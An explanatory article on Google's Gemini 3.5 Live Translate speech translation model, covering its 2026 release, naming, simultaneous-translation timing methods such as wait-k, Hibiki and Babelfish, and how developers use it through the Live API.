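# Gemini 3.5 Flash Live Translate: Google's real-time speech translation model

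## What Google released in June 2026

Gemini 3.5 Live Translate is a speech translation model that Google released on 9 June 2026. It takes in speech in more than 70 languages and speaks a translation a few seconds behind the speaker, without waiting for them to finish. Live Translate belongs to Gemini, Google's family of AI models, and does only speech translation. Travellers can use it in the Google Translate app, companies can use it in Google Meet video calls, and programmers can build it into their own products through an API. On 2 December 2026, Google began replacing it with Gemini 4 Live Translate.

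### The announcement

Google's launch post, *Fluid, natural voice translation with Gemini 3.5 Live Translate*, describes a model that produces translated speech continuously while the audio is still coming in. The model detects the spoken language automatically, even when people mix several languages. The translated speech keeps the speaker's intonation, pacing and pitch, and stays "just a few seconds behind the speaker" for as long as the connection to the model lasts. All of the generated audio carries SynthID, an inaudible watermark that identifies it as AI-generated. Product manager Anuda Weerasinghe and software engineer Tony Lu wrote the post, according to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026).

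The model detects the source language automatically. According to Google's developer guide, *Live translation with Gemini Live API*, the developer sets the target language, and the model translates into English if the developer doesn't set one. PPC Land reported that users need to select neither language beforehand, which is wrong about the target language, at least for developers.

The launch post gives no figure for the lag, and "a few seconds" could mean two or six. Google gave a rough figure six months later, when it was advertising the successor. *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live* (McNeal, 2026) reports Google's statement that the new model cut the wait before translation starts from over three seconds to under two, which implies that Live Translate takes more than three seconds to start.

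Google released the model through three channels in June 2026. Developers got a public preview, so anyone could build with the model, but Google might still change it. They could use it through Google AI Studio, a website for trying out models, or the Live API, Google's interface for streaming audio to and from a Gemini model over a connection that stays open. In Google Meet, selected business customers of Workspace, Google's office software, got a private preview, with a wider rollout to follow later in the year. Google also added the model to the Translate app on Android and iOS worldwide.

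Meet stood to change the most, since its existing translation covered five languages and worked only to and from English. Google promised more than 70 languages and over 2,000 combinations in one meeting. The second number mostly follows from the first, since 70 languages make 70 × 69 / 2 = 2,415 pairs if every language can be paired with every other.

### The basic concepts

Suppose a traveller tells a taxi driver in German, *Ich habe den Schlüssel im Hotel vergessen* ("I left the key at the hotel"). Word for word, this is "I have the key in the hotel forgotten", with the main verb at the end.

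A cascade handles this sentence with three separate systems. One turns the sound into German text, another translates the text into English, and a third reads the English aloud. Each step adds delay. McHugh-Johnson (2025) writes in *How AI made Meet's language translation possible*, an article on Google's blog, that earlier chains often lagged by 10 to 20 seconds. That is Google's figure for the technology it was replacing, and a cascade doesn't have to be that slow. Converting the sentence to text also removes the traveller's pitch and hurry, and the last system reads the words in a stock voice.

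A direct speech-to-speech model is a single model that takes in the German audio and produces English audio. Because it doesn't have to reduce the speech to plain text along the way, it can preserve information about the voice. Voice transfer means making the translated speech resemble the original speaker's voice, pitch and pacing. When it works well, the driver hears English that sounds like the panicked traveller.

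Translation systems also differ in when they start translating. Turn-based translation begins only after the traveller has said *vergessen* and fallen silent. Simultaneous translation begins while the traveller is still talking, which is difficult because of German word order. The system can say "I" almost at once, but the verb comes next in English and the traveller hasn't said it yet in German, so the system has to wait or guess. Google describes its model as balancing waiting for context, to improve quality, with translating immediately, to keep up. This timing is separate from how many systems produce the translation. A cascade can also work simultaneously if its parts pass along fragments of a sentence, and a direct model can work turn by turn.

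Latency is how far the translation lags behind the speaker, in seconds. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, defines two measures of it in the *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate) Model Card* (2026), the document that states the model's basis, tests and limits. Initial latency runs from the start of the original speech to the start of the translated speech. Word-level latency runs from the end of a source word to the start of its translation, averaged over the words. If *Schlüssel* ends 1.2 seconds into the recording and "key" begins at 4.0 seconds, the latency for that word is 2.8 seconds. A system that starts promptly but then falls behind can have low initial latency and high word-level latency.

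Huib Kleinhout, who leads product management for audio quality in Meet, told McHugh-Johnson that a delay of two to three seconds was "sort of a sweet spot". Listeners found faster translation hard to understand, and slower translation got in the way of conversation.

In these terms, Google documents Live Translate as simultaneous translation with voice transfer. It also looks like a direct speech-to-speech model because Google's developer page, *Gemini 3.5 Live translate*, describes one "audio-to-audio model", though that term covers only the input and output. The model can also return written transcripts of both the original and the translation, and Google has not published whether it uses text as an internal step.

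### The name

Google staff called the model "Gemini 3.5 Flash Live Translate" in posts about the launch. Flash is Google's label for its faster, cheaper models. The word does not appear in the official name or in the code developers use to select the model, gemini-3.5-live-translate-preview.

Google DeepMind's model card lists Gemini 3 Pro as the model's basis and refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for the architecture, training data, hardware and software. A revised card of 26 August, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026), gives the same basis for Live Translate and for two new transcription models. The "3.5" and "Flash" in the name therefore do not mean that Google built the model on Gemini 3.5 or on a Flash model. Google has not documented how it got from a Pro model to one fast enough for live speech. The August card describes the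 audio models as "cost-efficient and fast", which may be all that the staff meant by "Flash".

On 8 October 2026 Google deprecated gemini-3.5-flash, a general-purpose model, and it now sends requests for that model to gemini-3.6-flash. Because the names are similar, people could mistake this for the retirement of the translation model, which is a separate model.

"Live translate" is also the name of a feature in the Translate app, which existed before the model did. Google has changed the technology behind the feature more than once.

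### How Google got there

Google Translate launched in April 2006 as a statistical service that learned from patterns in large collections of translated text. By the time Live Translate came out, Google's products were translating about a trillion words a month. Most work on speech translation used cascades until 2019, when Google researchers published Translatotron, an experimental model that showed speech could be translated directly into speech in another language. Its translations were somewhat worse than a cascade's.

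The first product that led to Live Translate was a speech translation feature in Google Meet. Fredric Lindstrom, who leads Meet's audio engineering, told McHugh-Johnson that the team started work around 2023 and thought it might take five years. Google introduced the feature in May 2025 as a beta for paying subscribers, in English and Spanish only. In August, the Pixel 10 phones added translation for phone calls, in a voice resembling the caller's. Meet's feature also supported Italian, Portuguese, German and French by September, and according to PPC Land it became generally available to business customers on 27 January 2026.

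The closest predecessor is a beta that Google added to the Translate app on 12 December 2025 for people wearing headphones. In *Improved Gemini audio models for powerful voice interactions*, Xu and Sainath list features for it that closely match those Google published six months later: 70 languages and 2,000 language pairs, preserved intonation, pacing and pitch, automatic language detection, background noise filtering, and support for several languages in one session.

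On the feature list alone, the June 2026 release looks more like the wide release of something Google already had than the debut of a new ability. The main change was availability. The December beta started on Android phones in the United States, Mexico and India, and developers could not build with it. Xu and Sainath promised them access in 2026, and the June release delivered it. Conversations also worked differently in the beta. An English speaker talking with a Hindi speaker would hear English in real time, but the phone spoke the Hindi aloud only once the English speaker had finished. The June announcement emphasises continuous translation, and the developer guide says that the model translates "without waiting for turns".

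### Release stages up to December 2026

The model's status differs by channel, and Google's own pages disagree about one of them.

| Channel | Live Translate | Gemini 4 Live Translate |
|---|---|---|
| Google Translate app | Rollout on Android and iOS from 9 June 2026 | Rollout from 2 December 2026 |
| Live API and Google AI Studio | Public preview from 9 June 2026 | Available from 2 December 2026 |
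| Google Cloud | Preview from August 2026 | Not among the channels named at launch |
| Google Meet | Private preview from June 2026; eligible paid plans from 22 October | Google AI subscribers from 2 December 2026; business customers later |

When Google (2026) opened the Meet feature beyond its private preview on 22 October, it supported 63 languages, fewer than the "70+" announced in June, though participants could now combine any of them in one meeting. Steele (2026), in *Google Meet expands real-time translation across 63 languages*, reports that it went to consumers on the Google AI Pro and Ultra plans, customers on several paid Workspace tiers, and schools with Google AI Pro for Education. Access was to widen into early November. Guests without a plan can use the feature if the meeting's organiser has one.

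Google's pages disagree about the model's release stage for developers. Google Cloud's listing, *Gemini 3.5 Live Translate*, gives the launch stage as "Preview" and the release date as August 2026. That date is probably when the model reached Google Cloud's Agent Platform, a service for corporate developers, since the June model card names only the Translate app, AI Studio and the Gemini API as channels. Google's model page for the API still had the preview label in September. But Google DeepMind's product page, *Live dialogue*, lists 3.5 Live Translate under "General Availability", the stage that follows preview. The DeepMind page is more recent, because it also covers Gemini 3.8 Live, which Google released on 15 September, but it does not specify which channel the label refers to.

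The only code that Google's developer pages give for Live Translate ends in "-preview", which suggests that the API version is still in preview. Google normally gives a finished model a new code without that ending and announces it in the API's release notes, as it did for the transcription models on 26 August and for Gemini 3.8 Live in September. Google's notes up to 13 October have no such entry for Live Translate, and Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies them, has none between 27 October and 3 December. The lack of an entry is weaker evidence than it seems, because Google's notes also omit the model's June launch.

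Live Translate probably never left preview on the Live API, AI Studio or Google Cloud. "General Availability" probably refers to the Translate app, where anyone could use the model from the summer, and perhaps to Meet after October. Developers who need the stability that general availability implies can't count on the DeepMind page for it.

The question has mattered somewhat less since 2 December, when *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate* (Li and Crew, 2026) announced the successor. Its model code, gemini-4-live-translate, does not include "-preview". According to the release note that Releasebot copied, the new model costs the same per token (the unit in which Google bills audio and text), starts translating in roughly half the time, and is more accurate and idiomatic in difficult language pairs. It still matches the speaker's voice by default, but developers can now choose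 from more than 2,000 preset voices instead.

In the same note, Google advertises "4,900+ language pairs", up from the 2,000 it claimed for the older model. The increase may only reflect a change in counting, since Google says both models support "more than 70" languages. If German to English and English to German count as two pairs, 71 languages make 71 × 70 = 4,970 pairs.

The gain in speed is more substantial, if Google's figures are accurate, but it seems at odds with what Kleinhout said in 2025. The Meet team had found that a delay of two to three seconds worked best. Live Translate starts a little later than that, and the new model starts a little earlier. Google has not said whether it measured all three figures in the same way. A quick start may also be harmless as long as the words that follow are not rushed.

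The change in Meet is gradual. According to *Google Meetの翻訳も「Gemini 4 Live Translate」へ、待機時間が2秒未満に短縮* (2026), a report from the Japanese mobile news site ケータイ Watch, Google announced the switch on 3 December, a day after starting a staged rollout. McNeal adds that Workspace customers will wait somewhat longer than individual subscribers, so some business meetings probably still run on the older model.

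Developers can also still use the older model. Google added it to the tables on its deprecations page in August without a shutdown date, according to techdevnotes (2026), a site that tracks changes to Google's documentation. The release notes up to 3 December contain no shutdown notice. People who use the Translate app cannot choose the model, and many of them may now be hearing Gemini 4 Live Translate.

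## How a system translates while the speaker is still talking

A simultaneous translation system has to start translating before it has received all the speech it needs. Waiting longer makes the translation more likely to be right but delays it. Captioning software can correct a mistake by rewriting the line on screen, but a system that translates into speech has to say the correction aloud after the listener has heard the mistake, and the extra speech puts it further behind.

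The German sentence *Ich habe das Buch gestern gelesen* ("I read the book yesterday") is, word for word, "I have the book yesterday read". As in the sentence about the hotel key, the main verb comes last. It is the sixth word in German but the second in English. *Habe* indicates a past action but not which one, so until the final word, a listener can't tell whether the speaker read the book, bought it or lost it.

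### Waiting a fixed number of words

The simplest policy is to stay a set number of words behind the speaker. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *STACL*, a paper from the Chinese technology company Baidu, called this "wait-k". The system listens to k words, then produces one word of translation for each further word it hears. Before it produces target word i, it has read

g(i) = min(k + i − 1, n)

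source words, where n is the length of the source sentence. The minimum is there because the system can't read more words than the sentence contains. Once the speaker finishes, the system produces whatever is left.

The German sentence has six words, so n = 6. The table gives the number of German words the system has received when it produces each English word.

| English word | German word it depends on | Wait-1 | Wait-3 | Wait-5 |
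|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Ich (1st) | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| read | gelesen (6th) | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| the | das (3rd) | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| book | Buch (4th) | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| yesterday | gestern (5th) | 5 | 6 | 6 |

With k = 1, the system can produce four of the five English words without guessing, but it has to choose the verb after hearing only *Ich habe*. With k = 3, it has also heard *Buch*, and "read" is a decent guess because that is what people mostly do with books. To be certain of the verb, k + 2 − 1 must be at least 6, so k must be at least 5. A wait-5 system is almost turn-based, since it says nothing until *gestern*, when the speaker is one word from the end.

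Setting k to 5 for German would delay some sentences unnecessarily and still be too low for others. *Ich las das Buch gestern* puts the earlier example in a different past tense, and its words come in the same order as the English. A wait-1 system could translate it without guessing, while a wait-5 system wouldn't start until the sentence was over. In *Ich habe das Buch, das du mir zum Geburtstag geschenkt hast, gestern gelesen* ("I read the book you gave me for my birthday yesterday"), the main verb is the thirteenth word, so k would have to be 12.

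An adaptive system decides after each new bit of speech whether to speak or wait. It could say "I" after *Ich*, wait for *gelesen*, and then say "read the book yesterday". When the speaker uses the other tense, it could keep pace throughout. It still has to wait when a German verb comes late, but it doesn't have to delay every other sentence by the same amount.

Wait-k did better than this might suggest, because Ma and colleagues trained their model to translate from incomplete sentences. One of their Chinese examples reads, word for word, "Bush president in Moscow with Putin meet". Their wait-2 model produced "met" after the first four words, because its training data contained many similar sentences about one person meeting another in some city. In Chinese-to-English translation, their wait-1 model scored 34.1 on BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a translation shares with reference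 translations. A model trained on complete sentences scored 21.8 on the same schedule and 43.2 when it could read the whole sentence first.

The guesses were often wrong. Ma and colleagues had bilingual speakers check 100 sentences in each direction. From German to English, the wait-3 model guessed ahead of the speaker in 44% of sentences, and only 26% of the words it guessed were right. The wait-5 model guessed in 27% of sentences and got 56% of those words right, while the wait-7 model guessed in 8% and got 60% right. From English to German, where the verb arrives long before the translation needs it, the wait-5 model guessed in only 2% of sentences.

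These were small models by today's standards, and a current one would surely guess better. But some errors don't depend on model size. Ma and colleagues took a Chinese sentence about US officials and a missing Saudi journalist, in which the last word describes the officials as "concerned". The wait-3 model predicted this correctly. When the researchers changed the last word to "dissatisfied", the model still produced "concerned", because the input up to that point was identical. The wait-5 model waited longer and translated the word correctly.

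A fixed rule sometimes fails at every reasonable k. An English sentence in the same paper describes the largest fire in the medical system "since the founding of new china". Chinese puts that phrase near the beginning, so the wait-3 model had to translate it long before the English speaker said it, and it output "in recent years" instead. Ma and colleagues concluded that a good system should wait until the end of this sentence.

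Counting words also works poorly when the translation needs more words than the original. Twenty Chinese words typically become about 25 in English, so a wait-3 system still has about eight words left to output when the speaker stops. Ma and colleagues fixed this by letting the system output an extra word at regular intervals. The backlog is worse for a system that speaks, because it can't deliver those words all at once as text can.

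### How models learn when to speak

Speech reaches a translation model as sound, without marked word boundaries, so a rule about words is hard to apply. Many recent systems instead learn the timing from examples in which each part of the translation arrives at a sensible moment. Ordinary translation data pairs a sentence with its translation but doesn't show when an interpreter could have said each word, so researchers create the timings artificially.

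Labiausse, Mazaré and colleagues (2025), in *High-Fidelity Simultaneous Speech-To-Speech Translation*, did this for Hibiki, a French-to-English system from the Paris laboratory Kyutai. They took an existing text translation model and gave it the French sentence one word at a time. After each French word, they recorded how probable the model found a particular English word. They then matched the English word to the French word that had raised its probability most. Write p(j, i) for the probability of target word j, given the first i source words and the target words before j. Hibiki's method matches target word j to the source position i that gives the largest value of

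log p(j, i) − log p(j, i − 1).

In their example, the probability of "into" leaps when the French word *en* appears, so "into" should wait for *en*.

The German sentence shows a weakness in this method. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of "read" is 1% after *Ich habe das*, 20% after *Buch*, still 20% after *gestern*, and 90% after *gelesen*. A difference between logarithms measures a ratio, and the probability rises twentyfold at *Buch* but only four and a half times at *gelesen*. The method therefore matches "read" to *Buch*, two words too early, although *Buch* is only a strong hint of the verb. If the object had been *das Ding* ("the thing"), which gives no hint of the verb, the biggest jump would have come at *gelesen*.

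To allow for errors like this, Labiausse and colleagues required the English speech to lag at least two seconds behind the matched words, which is longer than most people need to say *gestern gelesen*. To make the training audio, they located each word in the recordings and inserted silence wherever the English would have come too soon. They used about 40,000 hours of speech in each language for this stage. For a final set of about 900 hours, they regenerated the English with a speech synthesiser that could pause when it was early and speed up when it was late.

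The trained model needs no separate rule for when to speak. It generates audio continuously, at 12.5 steps per second, and outputs silence when it should wait.

Labiausse and colleagues also trained versions of Hibiki on examples with cruder timing, which allows a direct comparison of fixed and adaptive delays. They scored quality with BLEU, computed on a transcript of the translated speech, and lag with LAAL, a measure of average latency.

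| Timing in the training examples | BLEU | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| No added lag | 4.2 | 2.46 s |
| Constant lag of 2 seconds | 10.0 | 2.49 s |
| Constant lag of 10 seconds | 22.5 | 9.02 s |
| Each sentence starts after the original sentence ends | 25.6 | 21.49 s |
| Each word waits for its matched source word | 25.9 | 5.6 s |

Matching word by word was as accurate as waiting for whole sentences, with about a quarter of the lag. It was also more accurate and had less lag than using a constant ten-second delay. This is good evidence for adaptive timing, but French and English are a fairly easy pair because they mostly put the verb in the same place.

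In *Babelfish*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) measured predictability directly on the audio. Their system, from Xinjiang University and the translation-earbud maker Timekettle, translates between English and Chinese and produces only text. It is still a useful case because the researchers published every step and it outscored Live Translate on translation quality in their own tests.

The researchers started with Qwen3-Omni, an open model that can already translate a complete recording. A second model wrote a reference translation for each training recording. The researchers then played Qwen3-Omni the first 320 milliseconds of the recording, then the first 640, and so on to the end. Each time, they scored every token (a word or a piece of one) in the reference translation by the logarithm of the probability Qwen3-Omni gave it, based on the audio so far and the reference tokens before it.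 Three operations turn these scores into release times.

First, a token becomes eligible as soon as its score is within 1.0 of its score on the full recording. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, the token passes this threshold at about 37% of its final probability. In the invented example, "read" ends at 90%, so it has to reach about 33%. The 20% it gets from *Buch* isn't enough, so it doesn't become eligible until *gelesen*. The threshold avoids the mistake that Hibiki's method would make here, but only because of the numbers in this example. If *Buch* had raised "read" to 40%, Babelfish's method would have released it early too. Since the scores exist only every 320 milliseconds, the researchers draw a straight line between neighbouring scores to estimate when the token crossed the threshold.

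The next step is to take a running maximum, which gives each token the latest time among its own and those of all the tokens before it. "The" may become eligible as soon as the speaker has said *das*, but it can't come out before "read".

The finished system receives audio in 320-millisecond pieces, so the last operation rounds each timestamp up to the next multiple of 320 milliseconds, or to the end of the recording if that comes sooner.

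Here is the whole procedure on the German sentence, with invented times for a recording of 2.3 seconds.

| English token | Crosses the threshold | After the running maximum | After rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 320 ms | 320 ms | 320 ms |
| read | 2,050 ms | 2,050 ms | 2,240 ms |
| the | 700 ms | 2,050 ms | 2,240 ms |
| book | 980 ms | 2,050 ms | 2,240 ms |
| yesterday | 1,450 ms | 2,050 ms | 2,240 ms |

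The result is what a sensible interpreter might do: say "I", wait, then say the rest.

Deng and colleagues give a real example in which the translation is six Chinese tokens meaning roughly "this brought him to his senses". The method releases the first three tokens at 1,280 milliseconds and the other three at 1,920. Between 1,600 and 1,920 milliseconds, the score of one token rises from −7.969 to −0.537, which corresponds to a rise in probability from about 0.03% to 58%. The last two tokens cross the threshold sooner, but the running maximum delays their release until the token before them has crossed it too.

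The researchers then cut each recording into training examples. Each example contains the audio up to some point, the tokens released by then, and a stop marker. If another 320 milliseconds of audio releases nothing new, the next example has the same tokens, so the model learns to wait by stopping without adding anything. Once trained, Babelfish runs without the scores or the threshold. Every 320 milliseconds it receives the latest 24 seconds of audio along with its own earlier output, and either continues the translation or stops at once. It never revises what it has already produced.

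Both methods have a drawback because they depend on a model's predictions of what the speaker will say. A scoring model that is good at completing clichés will treat a cliché as known before the speaker has finished it. A system trained on those timings will then be most confident when a speaker is about to finish a familiar phrase in an unusual way.

### The design Google published in 2025

Google published its own design about seven months before it released Live Translate. *Real-time speech-to-speech translation* (Misiunas and Ablavatski, 2025) describes a direct speech-to-speech model with a two-second delay. Slator, a language-industry news site, reported in *Google Reveals ‘Secret Sauce’ Behind Its AI Live Speech Translation* (2025) that this system had already been running in Google Meet and on Pixel 10 phones for months. Google (2026) later confirmed that Meet's business customers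 were getting the same technology.

Misiunas and Ablavatski put the delay of earlier cascades at four to five seconds, but Google's other account of the same project gives 10 to 20 seconds. This makes it hard to know how much time the new design saved.

The translated speech in the training data is synthetic, as it is in Hibiki's. Google's engineers began with recordings of a single speaker, some of them computer-generated. They used speech recognition to transcribe the recordings and an alignment program to find when each word occurs in the audio. They then machine-translated the transcript and matched the words of the two texts. A speech synthesiser turned the translation into speech in a voice like the original speaker's, and a final alignment located each translated word in the new audio. Combined, the three alignments link each moment of the original speech to a moment of the translated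 speech. The engineers discarded recordings that the software couldn't align and translations that couldn't meet the required delay, then trained the model on the rest in pieces of up to 60 seconds.

Google made the model's training data with a cascade, the kind of system the model replaced. The model therefore learned to imitate any recognition or translation mistakes that the filters missed.

The model handles sound as audio tokens, which are numbers that stand for short pieces of audio. Each 100 milliseconds becomes a stack of tokens, in which the first tokens matter most and the later ones add fidelity. Sixteen tokens per stack, or 160 per second of speech, are usually enough for high-quality sound. A streaming encoder condenses the last ten seconds of the speaker's audio. A streaming decoder then predicts the next tokens of translated audio from that summary and its own output so far.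 At each step the decoder also produces one text token, which helps guide the audio and lets engineers score the translation without transcribing it first.

The delay comes from what Google calls lookahead. During training, the engineers shifted the correct translation later in time, by two seconds in the standard setting, so the model learned to produce each piece of the translation after receiving two more seconds of the original speech. A longer lookahead improved the translation in a Spanish and English test, but it also makes conversation harder. Computing adds to the delay, and the engineers reduced the computing time by storing the model's numbers less precisely. Two seconds plus some computing time is consistent with the delay of two to three seconds that Google's Meet team had found most comfortable.

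This is close to wait-k, but with the delay measured in seconds instead of words. Misiunas and Ablavatski write that the model can decide when to output translations, and it can presumably generate silence as Hibiki does. But the engineers choose the lookahead before training. They planned to make it more dynamic so that the system could adjust to languages whose word order differs greatly from English.

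A two-second delay is too short for some German sentences because the main verb comes at the end. *Ich habe das Buch gestern gelesen* takes about two seconds to say, so the verb would arrive roughly when the model needs it. The version with the birthday present takes four or five seconds, so the model would have to guess the verb, stall, or start the English sentence some other way. Google's filter probably removed many such sentences from the training data because their translations can't stay within the delay.

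The same filter may explain why Google could ship a product with a constant two-second lag when Labiausse and colleagues, who developed Hibiki, got very poor translations from one. They delayed every translation by two seconds, whether or not that was enough, while Google kept only the examples where it was. This is a guess, because the two teams didn't test their systems on the same material.

Niklas Blum, a director of product management at Google, confirmed Meet's encoder, decoder and two-second delay in *Google Real-Time Translator*, an interview with the German technology news site heise online. He added that the model retains nothing people said more than ten seconds earlier, so it could not use a name or topic from a minute ago to interpret an ambiguous word.

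But Blum also told heise that "we use specialized models for translation and Gemini for speech generation". Misiunas and Ablavatski don't mention Gemini, and they describe one model that does both jobs. Gemini may have provided the synthetic voices for the training data, or Google may have changed the product after writing the post, but neither source confirms either explanation. Blum's answer makes it risky to assume that "end-to-end", Google's term for the Meet system, rules out several models working together.

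According to the interview's introduction, Blum explains that the translator "looks ahead and anticipates what is being said", but Blum's answers include no such explanation. The phrase probably comes from the word "lookahead", which in Google's design means receiving more of the original speech before speaking the translation. A model trained this way may still learn to guess what comes next, as the wait-k models did, but it has to guess less when the lookahead is longer.

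### What is known about Live Translate's own design

Google has published much less about Live Translate than about the system it replaced in Meet. Live Translate is based on Gemini 3 Pro, which is the best clue to its design. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* describes that model as a sparse mixture-of-experts transformer, a network that reduces computation by using only some of its parts for each token. Gemini 3 Pro accepts audio but outputs only text, so Google must have added speech output, though it hasn't explained how.

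Live Translate can also take far more into account than the old Meet system could. Google DeepMind gives its input limit as 128,000 tokens. Even at 160 tokens per second, the rate at which the 2025 design represents translated speech, that would hold more than 13 minutes of audio, compared with the ten seconds Blum described. But Google hasn't stated how much of the earlier conversation the model actually uses when it translates.

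Google also has not explained how the model decides when to speak. Its launch post describes a balance that every simultaneous system has to strike. A constant lookahead, Hibiki's matched words and Babelfish's stop marker are all ways to strike it, and all would produce continuous speech.

Live Translate seems more likely to use adaptive timing than a constant delay. Misiunas and Ablavatski named a more flexible lookahead as the next step for languages with very different word orders, and Live Translate supports many of those. Google Cloud lists Korean, which puts the verb at the end even in simple sentences, so a two-second delay would often be too short. Google later implied a start-up time of more than three seconds, but this doesn't help decide between the two, because a longer constant delay, slower computing or a slower connection could each explain it.

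Anyone with access to the model could test whether its timing is adaptive by playing it the German sentences above. If it is, "read" should come later for *Ich habe das Buch, das du mir zum Geburtstag geschenkt hast, gestern gelesen* than for the short version. With a constant delay, "read" would come at about the same point in both, and the model would get the verb wrong more often. An average latency figure can't distinguish the two cases because it doesn't show how the delay varies from word to word.

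Google has disclosed just as little about the training. For the data, it refers only to the Gemini 3 Pro card, which describes a model that doesn't generate speech. Google may have reused the synthetic translations it built for Meet, which would have been an obvious starting point, but it has published nothing that confirms this.

Some press reports filled these gaps with claims that Google's documents don't support. PPC Land described Live Translate as "a specialized audio model rather than a general-purpose language model". Its task is specialised, but Google DeepMind says it is based on a general-purpose model.

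Comparable systems suggest that the model generates text as it translates. Google's 2025 design produces a text token at every step. Hibiki writes its translation as text alongside the audio, and when Labiausse and colleagues removed that text, BLEU fell from 25.9 to 17.1 and the average lag rose from 5.6 to more than 14 seconds. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing blog, says the model works with "no intermediate text representation", but Google has never claimed this.

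*SimulS2ST-Omni* (He, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent model for Chinese and English. One part writes the translated text for each chunk of speech, and a smaller part turns that text into sound. The paper compares this model with a version in which a single part does both jobs. When translating complete English recordings into Chinese, the two-part model scored 31.1 on BLEU and the single-part version scored 27.1, though the single-part version sounded more like the original speaker. Google's phrase "audio-to-audio model" could describe either version.

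Live Translate can return transcripts, but these don't show whether the model uses text internally. They could come from text it writes as it translates, or from speech recognition applied to the finished audio. The model probably does use text internally, because Google built it on a model that outputs only text, and Google's previous translation system worked that way.

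## The developer interface: inputs, languages, limits and price

Google has published much more about how to use Live Translate than about how it works. A developer's program opens a connection to the Live API, sets the target language and little else, then sends speech and receives translated speech until the connection closes.

### One session from start to finish

Suppose a museum guide gives tours in English and wants Polish visitors to hear them in Polish. An app on the guide's phone opens a WebSocket, a type of internet connection that lets both sides send messages at any time. The app's first message contains the model's code, a request for audio output, and the target language, "pl" for Polish. The app can also request a written transcript of the guide's words, the translation, or both.

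The app then starts sending sound from the microphone. Google requires raw 16-bit PCM, an uncompressed format that stores each measurement of the sound wave as a two-byte number. The input has a single channel with 16,000 measurements per second, and Google tells developers to send it in chunks of 100 milliseconds. Each chunk therefore contains

16,000 × 2 × 0.1 = 3,200 bytes.

The translated speech comes back at 24,000 measurements per second, two bytes each, so every second of Polish takes 48,000 bytes. The app receives the audio in pieces while the guide is still talking and plays them in order. Fragments of any transcripts the app requested arrive along with the audio.

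Google Cloud recommends sending audio in 100-millisecond chunks to balance throughput and latency. The app can't send a chunk until it has recorded all of it, so one-second chunks would add as much as a second of delay to a translation already several seconds behind. Ten-millisecond chunks would avoid most of that delay but require 100 messages per second.

An app that uses the WebSocket directly has to encode the audio as text, which makes it about a third larger. If the guide spoke and the translation played non-stop, the two streams would use about 384 megabytes an hour before compression. That hardly matters on a museum's Wi-Fi, but it might matter to someone using mobile data abroad.

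Google Cloud warns developers to keep the input at exactly 16 kHz (16,000 measurements per second) to prevent pitch shifts. Many microphones record at 48 kHz. If the app labels that recording as 16 kHz without converting it, the model receives speech at a third of its real speed, in a very deep voice.

The museum also shouldn't store its API key on the guide's phone, because the key is a password that lets a program use Google's service at the museum's expense. Instead, the museum's server can request a temporary token from Google and pass it to the phone. In Google's example, the token works once and expires after 30 minutes. The server can lock the target language into the token so that nobody can change it on the phone. If the museum wants the guide to choose the language, the server has to leave the translation settings out of the token and explicitly unlock them.

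### Target language and echo

Live Translate has only two translation settings, the target language and what Google calls echo. Echo controls what the model does when someone is already speaking the target language, and it is off by default.

Google advertises "bidirectional translation", but each session has a single target language, so the developer has to create two sessions for a two-way call. If Marta speaks Polish and Tom speaks English, one session takes the audio from Marta's microphone, translates it into English and plays it to Tom. The other translates Tom's audio into Polish and plays it to Marta.

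Marta greets Tom in English, which is already the target language. The model repeats her words if echo is on and stays silent if it is off.

The better setting depends on what else Tom can hear. If the app plays Marta's own voice quietly under the translation, echo should be off, or Tom will hear her greeting twice. Echo should be on if the app plays only the model's output, because otherwise he won't hear the greeting at all. Google Cloud recommends turning echo off for one-way interpreting. Google warns that background noise or music can distort the repeated speech. It doesn't explain how the model handles a half-Polish, half-English sentence under either setting.

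The setting's name has confused at least one developer, who turned echo off in AI Studio to get a written translation without the voice, then asked on Google's developer forum why the voice kept playing. The reply explained that the setting silences only speech already in the target language. An app can discard the translated audio and show just the transcript, but the model still generates the audio, so the developer presumably still pays for it.

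### Building larger conversations

Marta and Tom could also share one phone, and the app would send the same sound to both sessions. When Marta speaks Polish, the English session translates and the Polish session stays silent. When Tom replies in English, the opposite happens. Echo has to be off, or one session would repeat everything the other translates.

If the English translation of Marta's words plays through a loudspeaker, the microphone may also pick it up. The Polish session may then translate it back into Polish, and the two sessions could keep translating each other's output. Headphones avoid this. According to GeekRadar's *Google Translate starts speaking sooner* (2026), Google says it improved the successor's handling of such echoes.

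One session can handle several source languages, so the number of sessions depends mainly on how many languages people want to hear. If four people speak four different languages, the app can mix their audio and send it to four sessions, one per target language. It can also keep the speakers separate and send each person's audio to three sessions, one for each of the other languages, for a total of 12. With eight people and eight languages, mixed audio would require eight sessions and separate audio 56.

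Mixing the audio looks much cheaper, but it makes translation harder. Google Cloud warns that overlapping speakers can make the translation ambiguous, and Google says the model can get stuck on one voice when several people speak in quick succession. Separate audio should avoid both problems if each microphone picks up only one person.

Google also limits how many sessions can run at once. On the Agent Platform, the limit is 1,000 Live API sessions per project in Firebase, Google's platform for building apps. That is enough for 500 two-person calls like Marta and Tom's, or 250 of the four-language meetings with mixed audio, but only 83 with separate audio. Google also caps these projects at four million tokens per minute. This cap is less likely to matter, because 1,000 sessions with constant speech in both directions use about three million at the rate Google uses for billing. For developers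 who use the Gemini API directly, the limits depend on their usage tier.

### What the model leaves out

Google's conversational Live models use the same API for a different purpose. Gemini 3.8 Live, for example, can reason about a request and call outside software to carry it out. Google describes such a model as an assistant and Live Translate as an interpreter. An assistant waits for a pause, detects whether the person has finished, and responds, and it also has to handle interruptions. Live Translate has to keep translating while someone is speaking, so it processes sound continuously.

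Live Translate can't do almost anything else that an assistant can, such as search the web, call functions or follow written instructions. It accepts no text, images or video. Google says it restricts input to audio to keep the delay low.

The restrictions make the model simpler to use and probably safer. A developer doesn't need to prompt the model to translate a question like "What time does the train leave?" instead of answering it. If someone on a call says "cancel all my meetings", the model could mistranslate the request, but it has no tools to carry it out.

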